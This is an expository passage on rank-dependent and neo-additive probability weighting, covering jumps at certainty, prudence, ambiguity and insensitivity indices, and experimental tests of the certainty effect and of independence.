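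Two further axioms make the jumps the same size for all outcomes. Suppose a person is indifferent between a lottery over 0, 50 and 100 dollars and another over 0 and 50 dollars. If one percentage point of probability moves from 50 to 100 dollars in both, the second lottery gains more because 100 dollars is a new best outcome for it. Restoring indifference requires moving additional probability from 50 to 100 dollars in the first lottery. In the neo-additive model, this extra amount is λ/s, or 9.1 percentage points with the usual parameters. *Consistent optimism* requires the extra amount to be the same when the prizes are different, say 1,000 and 5,000 dollars. *Consistent pessimism* is the corresponding condition for a new worst outcome, where the extra amount is γ/s, or 20.8 points.

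Webb and Zank also assume that a person is indifferent between enough pairs of lotteries with different extremes, since otherwise her choices might not reveal the size of the jumps.

Tversky and Wakker's theorem on bounded subadditivity and Wakker's 2001 theorem on pessimism and optimism assume instead that w is continuous. Tversky and Wakker's proof requires this because it uses the chains of equally weighted steps described earlier, and the steps must be able to be arbitrarily small. With jumps of 0.07 and 0.16, a chain of ten equal steps from zero to one is impossible, because no probability has a weight of 0.9. The assumption in Wakker's theorem probably has a similar purpose. Jumps are still compatible with the properties themselves, since the neo-additive function has jumps and is both subadditive and first concave, then convex.

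### A separate utility for certainty

A separate utility function for sure outcomes could also explain the appeal of certainty, without any probability weighting. Suppose a person values x dollars at x if they are certain and at 0.84x if they are part of a lottery. She then chooses a certain 100 dollars, which she values at 100, over a coin toss between 105 and 110 dollars, which she values at 90.30. Her choice violates stochastic dominance because the coin toss always pays at least 105 dollars.

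If the utility function for lotteries is continuous, any gap between the utility of a sure amount and the utility of the same amount in a lottery leads to violations of dominance. If the sure amount has more utility, a person refuses some lotteries whose every outcome is slightly better than the sure amount. If it has less, she accepts some lotteries whose every outcome is slightly worse. Webb and Zank give a more general example in which the utility function depends on a lottery's support, the set of outcomes it can produce. Preferences of this kind can also violate dominance.

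A jump in the weighting function avoids this because it adds weight to the worst outcome of a lottery, whatever that outcome is. With the usual parameters, the coin toss is worth 107.28 dollars. Jaffray's formula also has a second utility function, v, but applies it to the worst outcome of every lottery, sure or not. Treating the worst outcome specially is also more sensible than giving a bonus for certainty alone, because one reason to value certainty is that it lets people plan, and someone facing the coin toss can plan on having at least 105 dollars.

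### What prudence leaves of the weighting function

Ordinary stochastic dominance permits every weighting function, but stronger forms permit far fewer. *Second-order* dominance also requires an aversion to spreading outcomes around an unchanged mean. A person with rank-dependent preferences who satisfies it has a concave utility function and a convex weighting function, except in the extreme case where only the worst outcome counts. This excludes a jump at zero and the concave first part of an inverse S.

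*Third-order* dominance adds prudence, a preference for facing a given risk when well off rather than when badly off. Let b be an upper limit on all outcomes. Lottery X dominates lottery Y at third order if X's mean is at least as high as Y's and, for every target t up to b, X's average squared shortfall from t is no larger than Y's. An expected-utility maximiser respects this order if u is increasing and concave and its slope falls more and more slowly as money increases.

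Wang and Wu (2025), in *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model*, prove what the third and all higher orders require of a weighting function. A rank-dependent person respects such an order in exactly two cases:

- w(p) = sp for p below one and w(1) = 1, with s above 0 and at most 1, and the utility function satisfies the condition that the same order imposes under expected utility.
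- w(p) = 0 for p below one and w(1) = 1, so that only the worst outcome matters, and the utility function can be any increasing function.

The weighting function must therefore be linear below one and can jump only at one. This rules out every smooth inverse S, any jump at zero, and the neo-additive model with a positive λ. It also rules out smooth pessimism. An example with linear utility shows why:

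| Lottery | Payoffs in dollars | Mean | Value if w(p) = p² | Value if γ = 0.16 and λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added risk | 100 (20%), 200 (80%) | 180 | 164 | 167.20 |
| Risk added to the high payoff | 100 (20%), 175 (40%), 225 (40%) | 180 | 156 | 167.20 |
| Risk added to the low payoff | 50 (10%), 150 (10%), 200 (80%) | 180 | 163 | 159.20 |

The two added risks increase the variance by the same amount, and adding the risk to the high payoff is better at third order. The person with the smooth function w(p) = p² nevertheless prefers to add it to the low payoff. She minds both the size of a risk and how much probability it affects, and the risk to the high payoff affects 80% of the probability instead of 20%. If w is a straight line below one, spreading out payoffs above the worst outcome matters only through its effect on expected utility, and only a fall in the worst outcome brings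 an extra penalty.

Louis Eeckhoudt and colleagues had found in 2020 that, if utility is linear and the weighting function is smooth, only w(p) = p respects third-order dominance. Wang and Wu recover the upper jump by dropping the smoothness assumption. They also show that the expected utility part and the worst outcome can have different utility functions, as in Jaffray's formula, without violating the dominance order. Such preferences generally do not fit rank-dependent utility.

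Under the theorem, a person can give extra weight to the worst outcome and remain prudent in every choice, but not if she also overweights unlikely prizes. This makes the upper jump easier to defend than the rest of the inverse S. The theorem does not show that a jump is rational, however, since expected utility with a prudent utility function satisfies the same requirement without one.

### The case for a jump at certainty

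Graciela Chichilnisky has argued that continuity is the unreasonable axiom. *The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky, 2009) examines Kenneth Arrow's version, *monotone continuity*. Suppose act f is preferred to act g, and a sequence of events shrinks to the impossible event. Arrow's axiom requires that, far enough along the sequence, changing the outcomes of f and g on these events cannot reverse the preference. Chichilnisky proves that this is equivalent to *insensitivity to rare events*, which means that for any two acts there is a probability below which events do not affect the choice between them, even if they are catastrophic.

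Her alternative treats two acts as similar only if their outcomes are similar in practically every state. A dollar with a tiny risk of death is then not similar to a safe dollar, so continuity no longer requires anyone to accept the risk. A person can maximise expected utility while also limiting the worst losses in a catastrophe, which Chichilnisky considers rational. In an earlier article, *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000), she stressed that global environmental risks are effectively irreversible, so nobody can learn about them by experiment.

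Chichilnisky's criterion adds a second term to expected utility rather than a jump to w. This term is based on a measure that is additive for finitely many events but not for infinitely many, like the "random whole number" described earlier. Such a measure can give a large weight to one very unlikely event and none to another that is equally unlikely. If both would bring the same catastrophe, it is hard to see why a person should fear only one of them. A jump in w treats the two events alike, but Chichilnisky's theorem does not support such a jump.

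### The case against

Wakker (1988) argued in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that a person who violates independence will always prefer not to have information in some situation. The following example, with λ = 0.07, γ = 0.16 and linear utility, shows how a jump leads to this. A game has a 50% chance of ending with nothing. Otherwise, the player receives the option she has chosen, either 100 dollars for certain or a 95% chance of 120 dollars.

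If she learns before choosing that the game is still on, she takes the sure 100 dollars, because the alternative is worth only 96.18 to her. Viewed from the start, that is a 50% chance of 100 dollars, which she values at 45.50. If she must choose without knowing, she takes the larger prize and has a 47.5% chance of 120 dollars, which she values at 52.29. She would therefore pay up to about 6.80 dollars to avoid free information that could only help her choose.

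She can avoid this by deciding in advance to go for the 120 dollars and keeping to that plan after hearing the news. But then, because of a risk she no longer faces, she must turn down a sure 100 dollars that she prefers at that moment.

A jump also distorts how much a person spends on safety. With γ = 0.16, she would give up almost as much to eliminate a one-in-a-trillion risk of the worst outcome as to eliminate a 1% risk. Cutting the risk from 1% to one in a trillion has a weight of less than 0.008, even though it removes nearly all the danger. Webb's insurance example shows that a jump can also leave her with no best choice when she can choose her level of protection freely.

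The most damaging objection to the dollar example is that nobody's survival is certain. If a person already has some chance of dying today, death is the worst outcome whether or not she takes the dollar, and the upper jump affects both options equally. She should then accept the dollar if the added risk is small enough, just as she does before the operation. The same applies to global catastrophes that already have a positive probability. A jump at one gives a reason to eliminate such a risk, but no special reason to avoid increasing it.

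One could keep the jump relevant by assuming that people treat very small risks as zero. *Security and Potential Level Preferences with Thresholds* proposes thresholds in how people perceive the best and worst outcomes, because experiments contradict the models of Gilboa, Jaffray, Cohen and Essid when good or bad outcomes have low probabilities. With a threshold, everyday life can count as safe, and a risk large enough to notice can still cause a sudden drop in value. But a person who ignores risks below one in 100,000 will accept the dollar with a one-in-ten-million risk of death, which the jump was supposed to prevent.

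## Events without known probabilities

People respond even less to differences in likelihood when they bet on sport, share prices or the weather than when they bet on draws from an urn whose contents they know. Amos Tversky and Craig Fox estimated decision weights for six *sources of uncertainty*. A source is a group of events that one mechanism produces. The six were chance (draws from an urn of known composition), the point spreads of a playoff basketball game and the 1992 Super Bowl, the weekly change in the Dow Jones index, and the temperatures in San Francisco and Beijing.

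Tversky and Wakker give the median indices of lower subadditivity (d), upper subadditivity (d′) and sensitivity (s). Uncertain events have no natural measure to average over, so these figures are averages over the pairs of events in each experiment. The last column shows each s divided by the s for chance in the same study.

| Study | Source | d | d′ | s | s relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
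| 1 | Chance | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1 | Basketball | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 1 | San Francisco temperature | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Chance | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | Super Bowl | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 2 | Dow Jones | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | Chance | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 3 | San Francisco temperature | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Beijing temperature | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

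Every uncertain source has a larger d, a larger d′ and a smaller s than chance. If the weights follow a straight line between the two ends, ten percentage points of probability add 0.072 to the weight for chance in the third study, but only 0.042 for the temperature in Beijing. Compared with chance, the lower index d increases proportionally more than the upper index d′ for every uncertain source. It exceeds d′ for basketball and for San Francisco in the third study, but not for chance.

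The pattern also holds for most individuals. In the second study, 32 of 40 people were less sensitive to the Super Bowl and the Dow Jones, taken together, than to chance. The mean s was 0.61 for those two sources and 0.75 for chance. The two sensitivities correlated at 0.53 across people, so insensitivity is partly a characteristic of the person, though this correlation leaves nearly three quarters of the variance unexplained.

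Tversky and Fox also compared the sources without estimating any weights. Suppose a person finds a bet on "below 60 degrees" as good as a 30% chance of the same prize, and a bet on "60 to 70 degrees" as good as a 25% chance. If she is less sensitive to temperature than to chance, a bet on "below 70 degrees" should be no better than a 55% chance. For all five uncertain sources, people satisfied this condition and its mirror image near certainty significantly more often than the opposite conditions.

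In another demonstration, 113 stockbrokers chose between bets on the temperature in New York on the afternoon of 1 April 1991:

| Larger prize | Smaller prize | Chose the larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 if below 60°F | $2,000 if above 70°F | 65% |
| $5,000 if above 80°F | $2,000 if below 70°F | 58% |
| $5,000 if below 60°F or above 80°F | $2,000 for certain | 32% |

The bets in the bottom row combine the bets in the two rows above. Under expected utility, anyone who takes the larger prize in both of those rows must also take it in the bottom row, whatever she believes about the weather. Yet 31% of the brokers took the larger prize in both rows above and the certain 2,000 dollars in the bottom row, which was the most common pattern. Subadditivity predicts this pattern because the two extreme temperature ranges have less weight together than the sum of their separate weights, while the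 two ranges for the smaller prize together make that prize certain and gain weight. For losses, the most common pattern was the reverse.

People can be less sensitive to a source of uncertainty than to chance and still prefer betting on it. Stanford students preferred betting on the temperature in nearby San Francisco to betting on chance, and preferred chance to the temperature in Beijing, but they were less sensitive to both temperatures than to chance. Tversky and Wakker therefore separate sensitivity from *source preference*. In Daniel Ellsberg's best-known example, people prefer betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, whichever colour wins. This preference is called *ambiguity aversion*, where ambiguity means uncertainty without known probabilities.

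### Beliefs and the weighting of beliefs

A person can overweight an unlikely event because she thinks it more likely than it is, or because she gives a correct belief too much weight. When probabilities are known, only the second explanation is possible. When they are unknown, Fox and Tversky proposed a *two-stage model*, in which people first judge how probable an event is and then apply to this judgment the same weighting function w that they use for known probabilities.

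Judged probabilities can be subadditive even before they are weighted. George Wu and Richard Gonzalez (1999) found that they are additive except at the boundaries. An event raises the judged probability by about the same amount whichever event it is added to, but by more when it turns impossibility into possibility or possibility into certainty. A neo-additive capacity behaves the same way, so the jumps at zero and one may already be present in people's beliefs.

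A jump in beliefs is enough to make the capacity jump, even if w is continuous. Suppose a person judges an event of "true" probability p to have probability 0.05 + 0.85p, unless it is impossible or certain, and her weighting function w is Prelec's curve with exponent 0.65. As the event shrinks towards impossibility, her judgment approaches 0.05 and the weight approaches 0.13. As it grows towards certainty, her judgment approaches 0.90 and the weight approaches 0.79. The capacity therefore jumps by 0.13 at impossibility and by 0.21 at certainty. Evidence of jumps for natural events is thus weak evidence about the shape of w.

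The simple two-stage model requires that equal judged probabilities have equal weights, whatever the source of uncertainty. Michael Kilka and Martin Weber (2001) relaxed this by letting the weighting function depend on the source, and found that both the weighting and the judgments differed between sources. Their approach still relies on the probabilities people state, which may not match the beliefs they act on.

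Wakker (2004), in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, uses only choices to separate risk preference from belief. The *matching probability* m(A) of an event A is the probability of winning a prize that a person finds as good as winning the same prize if A occurs. The decision weight is then W(A) = w(m(A)). Decision weights can always be written this way, so the decomposition does not by itself restrict choices. Wakker's theorem makes it informative by showing that a person is less sensitive to uncertainty than to risk exactly when m is subadditive.

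Matching probabilities also show how the two kinds of insensitivity combine. Let w(p) = λ + sp and m(A) = τ + σP(A) between the ends, where P is an additive probability. Then

W(A) = (λ + sτ) + sσP(A).

The slopes multiply, so in the third study the slope of 0.42 for Beijing is the product of 0.72 for chance and about 0.58 for the change from chance to Beijing weather. The 0.58 comes from dividing group medians, so it is only an illustration. Anything that makes likelihoods harder to tell apart when probabilities are unknown lowers σ, and the person's usual insensitivity to known probabilities lowers the overall slope further.

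Whether σ describes beliefs is less clear. With Ellsberg's unknown urn, the matching probabilities of red and of black are both below one half, yet hardly anyone believes that both colours are unlikely. Wakker therefore allows for a third component, between belief and risk attitude, to cover source preference. Another option is to keep beliefs additive and give each source its own weighting function, as in the *source method* that Mohammed Abdellaoui and others introduced in 2011. For bets on Beijing weather, distorted beliefs with the usual weighting can imply the same choices as additive beliefs with source-specific weighting. Only further evidence, such as judged probabilities, can favour one description.

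### A set of probabilities around a central one

Chateauneuf and colleagues show that the neo-additive model also describes a person who does not distort probabilities but is unsure which ones are correct. Take again three horses, A, B and C, with central probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let λ = 0.07 and γ = 0.16, so s = 0.77. Suppose the person considers possible every probability measure that gives each horse at least 77% of its central probability. Horse A then has a probability of at least 0.154, B at least 0.231 and C at least 0.385. The remaining 0.23 can go to any horse or be split among them, so the probability of A can range from 0.154 to 0.384.

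The lowest expected utility of an act over this set results from placing all of the free 0.23 on the worst outcome, and the highest from placing it on the best:

- lowest = s × expected utility + (λ + γ) × u(worst)
- highest = s × expected utility + (λ + γ) × u(best)

The two are then averaged, with weight γ/(λ + γ) on the lowest and λ/(λ + γ) on the highest. The sum λ + γ cancels, which leaves the neo-additive value, γ × u(worst) + λ × u(best) + s × expected utility. With linear utility, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if horse A wins is worth between 15.40 and 38.40 dollars over the set. The weights are about 0.70 on the lowest value and 0.30 on the highest, so the average is 22.40 dollars, which matches the value from horse A's capacity of 0.224.

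Under this reading, λ + γ is the size of the set, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities it gives to each event that is neither impossible nor certain. Chateauneuf and colleagues therefore call λ + γ the degree of ambiguity, and treat γ/(λ + γ) as the person's pessimism about that ambiguity.

The results for chance are hard to reconcile with this interpretation. In Tversky and Fox's third study, d and d′ add up to 0.25 for draws from an urn with known contents. These draws involve no ambiguity, so λ + γ would be zero if it measured ambiguity alone. Applying the model to matching probabilities instead of decision weights avoids the problem, because the response to known probabilities then drops out. In that case, the size of the set is 1 − σ, or about 0.42 for Beijing.

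### Measuring insensitivity when beliefs are unknown

To find σ for an Ellsberg urn, experimenters can assume that people consider the colours equally likely, but they can't make a similar assumption about share prices. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) avoided the need for one by choosing events so that people's beliefs about how likely they are cancel out.

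Their method needs three mutually exclusive events, one of which must occur. The experimenter measures the matching probability of each event and of each pair. Let m₁ be the average for the single events and m₂ the average for the pairs. If matching probabilities are additive, m₁ must be 1/3 and m₂ must be 2/3, because each event appears in exactly one single and two pairs. This is true whatever the person believes. The two indices measure departures from these values:

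- ambiguity aversion: b = 1 − m₂ − m₁
- ambiguity-generated insensitivity, or *a-insensitivity*: a = 1 − 3(m₂ − m₁)

Suppose a person's beliefs about three ranges of a share price are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and her matching probabilities equal 0.10 + 0.75P, where P is her belief. The single events have matching probabilities of 0.25, 0.325 and 0.475, which average 0.35, and the pairs average 0.60. So b = 0.05 and a = 1 − σ = 0.25. Beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same averages. Although b is positive, she prefers the ambiguous bet for every event she considers less than 40% likely. Many experiments have found ambiguity aversion for likely events and ambiguity seeking for unlikely ones.

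In an earlier version of the article, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment with 104 students in Rotterdam. The events were changes in the Amsterdam stock index during the session, such as a fall of more than 0.2%, and the prize was 20 euros. Some students had 25 seconds for each list of choices. The average a was about 0.15 without time pressure and 0.34 with it. It returned to its usual level when the same students were no longer under time pressure. Time pressure had no significant effect on b, which was slightly negative.

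This result suggests that *a* depends on how well people process likelihoods. Time pressure did not change the stock index, so it gave people no new reason to consider more probabilities possible. However, hurried people may perceive more ambiguity because they have less time to form an opinion. Some individuals also have a negative *a*, meaning that they respond too strongly to likelihood, and a set of probabilities cannot have a negative size. "Insensitivity" is therefore the safer name, because it describes the choices without assuming what produces them.

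Careless answers could also explain the effect of time pressure on a. If hurried students answer more randomly, their matching probabilities for single events and pairs move closer together, and a rises. Students under time pressure contradicted themselves more often, for instance by valuing a pair of events less than one of its members. The effect on a remained when Baillon and colleagues left out the observations with the most serious contradictions of this kind.

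Estimates of a vary widely. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) quotes a range of 0.41 to 0.61, which Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey took from Kilka and Weber's data. That is well above the 0.15 for unhurried students in Rotterdam, but Kilka and Weber used different events and relied on judged probabilities, so the two results are not directly comparable. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) found a-insensitivity outside the laboratory too, and people with more of it were less likely to own shares or a private business.

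*Belief hedges* extends the method beyond three events and connects it with the neo-additive model. Under some technical conditions, including continuity for shrinking events of positive likelihood, a and b are the same for every suitable choice of events if and only if matching probabilities are neo-additive. Researchers can therefore test the model's straight line by dividing the same source into events in different ways and comparing a and b. But Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues advise using only events with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, because behaviour is irregular outside that range. With this restriction, a measures the slope in the middle and, like s, does not distinguish a jump from a steep bend.

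Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, examined very unlikely events in an experiment similar to Ellsberg's. About a third of the participants were close to neutral. The others overweighted the rare events, and gave them more weight in isolation than as parts of larger events. Someone who does this can lose money in a cycle of trades. If she values tickets on ten rare events at 2 dollars each, but all ten tickets together at 12, a trader can sell her the tickets one by one for a total of 20 dollars and buy them back as a bundle for 12.

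### Where subadditivity should fail

Subadditivity is doubtful when two vague events combine into one with a known probability. Tversky and Wakker imagine an urn with 100 red and green balls in unknown proportion, numbered from 1 to 100. A bet on drawing an even-numbered red ball has an unknown chance of winning, and so does a bet on an even-numbered green ball. A bet that covers both events wins on any even number, so its chance of winning is one half. Suppose an ambiguity-averse person finds each of the first two bets only as good as a 20% chance, and the combined bet as good as a 50% chance. Her matching probabilities for the two separate bets add up to 0.40, which is less than the 0.50 for the combined bet, so they violate lower subadditivity.

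Her decision weights may still satisfy subadditivity, because she may also overweight known small probabilities. With λ = 0.07 and s = 0.77, they narrowly violate it, since the parts have a combined weight of 0.448 and the whole has a weight of 0.455. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the parts have a combined weight of 0.52 and the whole has a weight of 0.42, so subadditivity holds.

Ellsberg's three-colour urn raises the same problem. It contains 30 red balls and 60 black and amber balls in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black or on amber, so their matching probabilities for black and amber are each below one third and sum to less than two thirds, the known probability of "black or amber". No neo-additive capacity with a positive lower jump can describe this pattern, because under that model the matching probabilities of black and amber would sum to more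 than that of "black or amber", by the size of the jump.

Wakker recalls that Tversky regarded the example as an exception, because the information about the urn makes black alone and amber alone especially unattractive. One can detect such cases with the indices a and b. If the 90 balls are numbered and the draws are divided into red, "odd but not red" and "even but not red", both indices should be zero. Dividing the same draws by colour produces departures from neutrality, so no single pair of indices describes a person's attitude to this urn.

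## Experiments on whether the nonlinearity lies at the endpoints

A straight weighting function with jumps at zero and one can give nearly the same weights as a smooth inverse S to the probabilities that experimenters usually test. Their predictions differ when two lotteries gain the same chance of the same prize without changing their best and worst outcomes. In Colin Camerer's question, a 20% chance of 10,000 dollars and a 10% chance of 25,000 dollars both gain a 40% chance of 10,000 dollars. If the straight function has a slope of 0.77, this adds 0.308 × u(10,000) to the value of each lottery, so nobody has a reason to switch. On Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curve, it adds 0.213 × u(10,000) to the safer lottery and 0.234 × u(10,000) to the riskier one, so some people should switch to the riskier one.

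### Edges and interior of the triangle

Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, compares such predictions in a diagram that goes back to Jacob Marschak. It shows all lotteries over three fixed prizes, which can be called low (L), middle (M) and high (H). The horizontal axis gives the probability of the low prize, p_L, and the vertical axis that of the high prize, p_H. The middle prize has the remaining probability. The possible lotteries fill a triangle:

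- The corner at the origin is the middle prize for certain.
- Lotteries on the left edge cannot pay the low prize.
- Lotteries on the bottom edge cannot pay the high prize.
- Lotteries on the sloping edge cannot pay the middle prize.

An indifference curve connects lotteries that a person finds equally good. In rank-dependent utility, the value of a lottery in the triangle is

u(L) + w(1 − p_L)[u(M) − u(L)] + w(p_H)[u(H) − u(M)],

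so where w has a slope w′, the slope of the indifference curve is

[w′(1 − p_L) / w′(p_H)] × [u(M) − u(L)] / [u(H) − u(M)].

Under expected utility the first factor is 1 everywhere, and the indifference curves are parallel straight lines that are steeper for people who dislike risk more. With a neo-additive weighting function the first factor is also 1 everywhere inside the triangle, so the curves there are the same as under expected utility. The value jumps at only two edges. It rises by γ[u(M) − u(L)] on reaching the left edge, where the low prize becomes impossible, and falls by λ[u(H) − u(M)] on reaching the bottom edge, where the high prize becomes impossible. It does not jump at the sloping edge, because losing the middle prize changes neither the best outcome nor the worst.

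A smooth inverse S also bends the indifference curves inside the triangle, mostly near the edges. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, each increase of ten percentage points between 20% and 70% raises the weight by 0.051 to 0.060, so people with this weighting function would choose much like expected-utility maximisers in the middle of the triangle. Finding few violations of expected utility there is therefore weak evidence for jumps at the endpoints, but systematic violations are strong evidence against a function that is linear apart from those jumps.

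### Moving the Allais choices off the edge

Three of Allais's four lotteries lie on an edge or at a corner of the probability triangle, and the fourth is only one percentage point from the left edge. In 1989 John Conlisk tested a version in which all the lotteries lay inside the triangle. Violations of expected utility became much rarer and no longer mostly followed Allais's pattern.

Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, analysed 23 data sets with several thousand choices. Expected utility fitted well when both lotteries in a pair had the same set of possible outcomes, and poorly when they did not. Jumps at the endpoints predict roughly this pattern, but the neo-additive model predicts choices that agree with expected utility whenever two lotteries have the same best and worst outcomes, even if their other outcomes differ. This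 would include a choice between a lottery over 10 and 30 dollars and a lottery over 10, 20 and 30 dollars. A test of the model would have to group such pairs with the others that have the same best and worst outcomes.

Some results that researchers have read as signs of curvature could equally come from jumps at the endpoints. In 1986 Soo Hong Chew and William Waller asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier option in several versions that differed only in a prize common to both. Wakker reports that 67% chose the riskier option when the common prize was the lowest one, 56% when it was the middle one and 50% when it was the highest. He takes this as support for an inverse S, since the first decline suggests pessimism about likely gains and the second suggests optimism about unlikely ones. But a weighting function that is linear between jumps at zero and one is enough to produce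 both declines. When the common prize rises from the lowest to the middle one, the safer option becomes certain and benefits from the jump at one. When it rises again, the safer option gains a chance of the highest prize and benefits from the jump at zero.

The same ambiguity affects the work of Michèle Cohen and Jean-Yves Jaffray, who compared the certainty effect with probability distortion in 1988. Wakker lists their data as evidence for an inverse S, but that description also fits a function with jumps at zero and one.

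### Shifts inside the triangle

Camerer's question is a cleaner test because the added prize does not change the extremes. Nine of the ten people who switched moved to the safer lottery. If switches were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

The usual inverse S explains this no better than two jumps do. People who move to the safer lottery act as if the step from 50 to 60% had more weight than the step from 10 to 20%. Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives the later step less weight (0.053 against 0.075), as does Prelec's curve with exponent 0.65 (0.069 against 0.077). The result counts against pure jumps, but it favours a function that is convex over much of its range rather than an inverse S. Across his whole experiment, Camerer found some indifference curves that became steeper towards the better lotteries and others that became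 flatter, and no theory explained all the data.

George Wu and Richard Gonzalez designed questions to trace how the effect of a common prize changes along the probability scale. Their 1996 data agree with an inverse S, and Wakker counts their study among the tests that confirm this shape without assuming a formula.

They also found a large shift with events instead of stated probabilities. Before the American election of 1996 they offered one group of 70 people these bets:

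- 300 dollars if a Democrat wins the presidency
- 350 dollars if a Democrat wins the presidency and the Democrats also win the House of Representatives

Only 35% chose the second, riskier bet. Another 70 people chose between the same bets, except that both also paid 300 dollars if a Republican won the presidency and the Democrats won the House, and 67% chose the riskier one. Both bets still paid nothing if the Republicans won everything, and the best payments were unchanged, so a neo-additive capacity implies no shift. The shift was in the opposite direction to Camerer's. In the first version, the safer bet's advantage is that it also pays if a Democrat wins the presidency and the Republicans win the House. This event had less weight once another winning event ranked above it, as a concave capacity implies. Which part of an inverse S the question tested depends on how likely people thought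 each result was, which is unknown. The added payment may also have made the riskier bet easier to understand, since that bet now paid whenever the Democrats won the House.

In one such test, a 1994 experiment by Wakker, Ido Erev and Elke Weber, most violations looked like random choice. In 1998, Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete found pessimism but also violations of the inverse S. Curved weights nevertheless improve the fit to larger collections of choices. *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) fits data from nine studies with two versions of nonlinear weighting, one applied to separate probabilities and the other to cumulative probabilities. Each version adds one parameter to expected utility and fits much better. This does not settle where the nonlinearity lies, because a one-parameter curve that describes the edges well improves the fit even if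 the interior is straight.

The conclusions about curvature also assume that weights depend on the payoffs' ranks. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019) dispute this assumption in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*. They found that relative weights changed by no more than about 3% when the ranks changed.

### Switches in the wrong direction

Chris Starmer found that the safer option lost support when it became certain, which contradicts both the usual smooth curve and the neo-additive model. For this switch to occur, the step from 90 to 100% must have less weight than the step from 10 to 20%, but on Tversky and Kahneman's curve it has almost four times as much (0.288 against 0.075).

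Many common-ratio experiments use questions that can hardly reveal the opposite of the certainty effect. Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, cite a review by Blavatskyy and colleagues of 143 such experiments that offered a sure payment. About a third use exactly the probabilities and relative prizes that Kahneman and Tversky chose in 1979, for which 80% of people initially prefer the sure payment. When most people start with the sure payment, most of those who switch must move away from it. Across these experiments, the size of the effect depends on the design, including the ratio by which the experimenter reduces the probabilities and whether the stakes are real.

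Jain and Nielsen therefore spread their questions over the whole triangle. The prizes were 10, 20 and 30 dollars, and people chose between 20 dollars for certain and one of 45 lotteries, some attractive and some poor. The same people also made the choice after the experimenters had mixed each option with a 25, 50 or 75% chance of 10 dollars. Independence requires the same answer to all four questions. In the main treatment, 118 students each answered 17 sets of four questions, in random order, and each student was paid the outcome of one choice.

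Students switched in 15% of cases when they first chose the sure 20 dollars and in 39% when they first chose the lottery. About two thirds of all violations ran against the certainty effect, and 81% of the students switched at a higher rate in that direction. The neo-additive model with non-negative jumps does not allow any of these switches, and neither does Prelec's curve when the lottery pays only 10 or 30 dollars.

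Errors probably explain some of the difference. Replacing most of each option with the same 10 dollars makes the options more alike, so mistakes become more common. Jain and Nielsen measured how clear each choice was by the share of students who chose the more popular option, and the asymmetry remained. But this measure describes the group, and a choice that divides the students can be easy for each of them.

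To test the role of the edge directly, Jain and Nielsen replaced the sure 20 dollars in another part of the experiment with a 90% chance of 20 dollars, a 5% chance of 30 and a 5% chance of 10. When the competing lottery can also pay 10 and 30 dollars, all the options have the same best and worst outcomes, so the neo-additive model reduces to expected utility. The rate of independence violations fell only from 25% to 22%. Unless nearly all the remaining violations are mistakes, most of the departure from independence in this experiment happens away from the edge.

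The small real prizes may partly explain why the certainty effect was weak here. The usual Allais pattern is most reliable with large hypothetical sums, so these results do not show that it is absent for such sums.

### Uncertainty equivalents

Most estimates of w come from comparisons between a lottery and sure amounts. According to Andreoni and Harbaugh, most experiments on risk use a small set of lotteries that often includes a sure thing, and in their own tests expected utility did better than they had anticipated. If people find certainty especially appealing, comparing every lottery with a sure amount can make the whole weighting function look curved.

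Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, compared lotteries with other lotteries instead. Suppose a lottery pays 10 dollars with probability p and otherwise 30 dollars. Its *uncertainty equivalent* is the probability q for which a chance q of 30 dollars, and otherwise nothing, is equally good. Under expected utility with u(0) = 0,

q = 1 − p(1 − θ), where θ = u(10)/u(30).

A plot of q against p must be a straight line whatever the utility function, so experimenters can test for linearity in probabilities without first estimating utility.

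The experiment used eight values of p and three pairs of prizes. For each lottery, 76 students in San Diego went down a list of alternatives in which q rose from 5 to 99%, and the experimenters paid each student according to one randomly selected choice. These are the average values of q, in per cent:

| Chance of the smaller prize | 10 or 30 dollars | 30 or 50 dollars | 10 or 50 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
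| 5% | 95.3 | 96.8 | 96.2 |
| 10% | 91.7 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| 25% | 82.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 |
| 50% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 73.9 |
| 75% | 60.7 | 79.0 | 65.5 |
| 90% | 56.0 | 77.7 | 59.8 |
| 95% | 53.8 | 76.7 | 56.5 |
| 100% | 54.1 | 75.1 | 52.4 |

Up to 75%, the averages lie close to a straight line, although a statistical test rejects exact linearity. Nearer to certainty, the values of the lotteries over 10 or 30 dollars stop falling. The sure 10 dollars has a slightly higher average than a 95% chance of 10 dollars with a 5% chance of 30, although the lottery can never pay less than 10 dollars.

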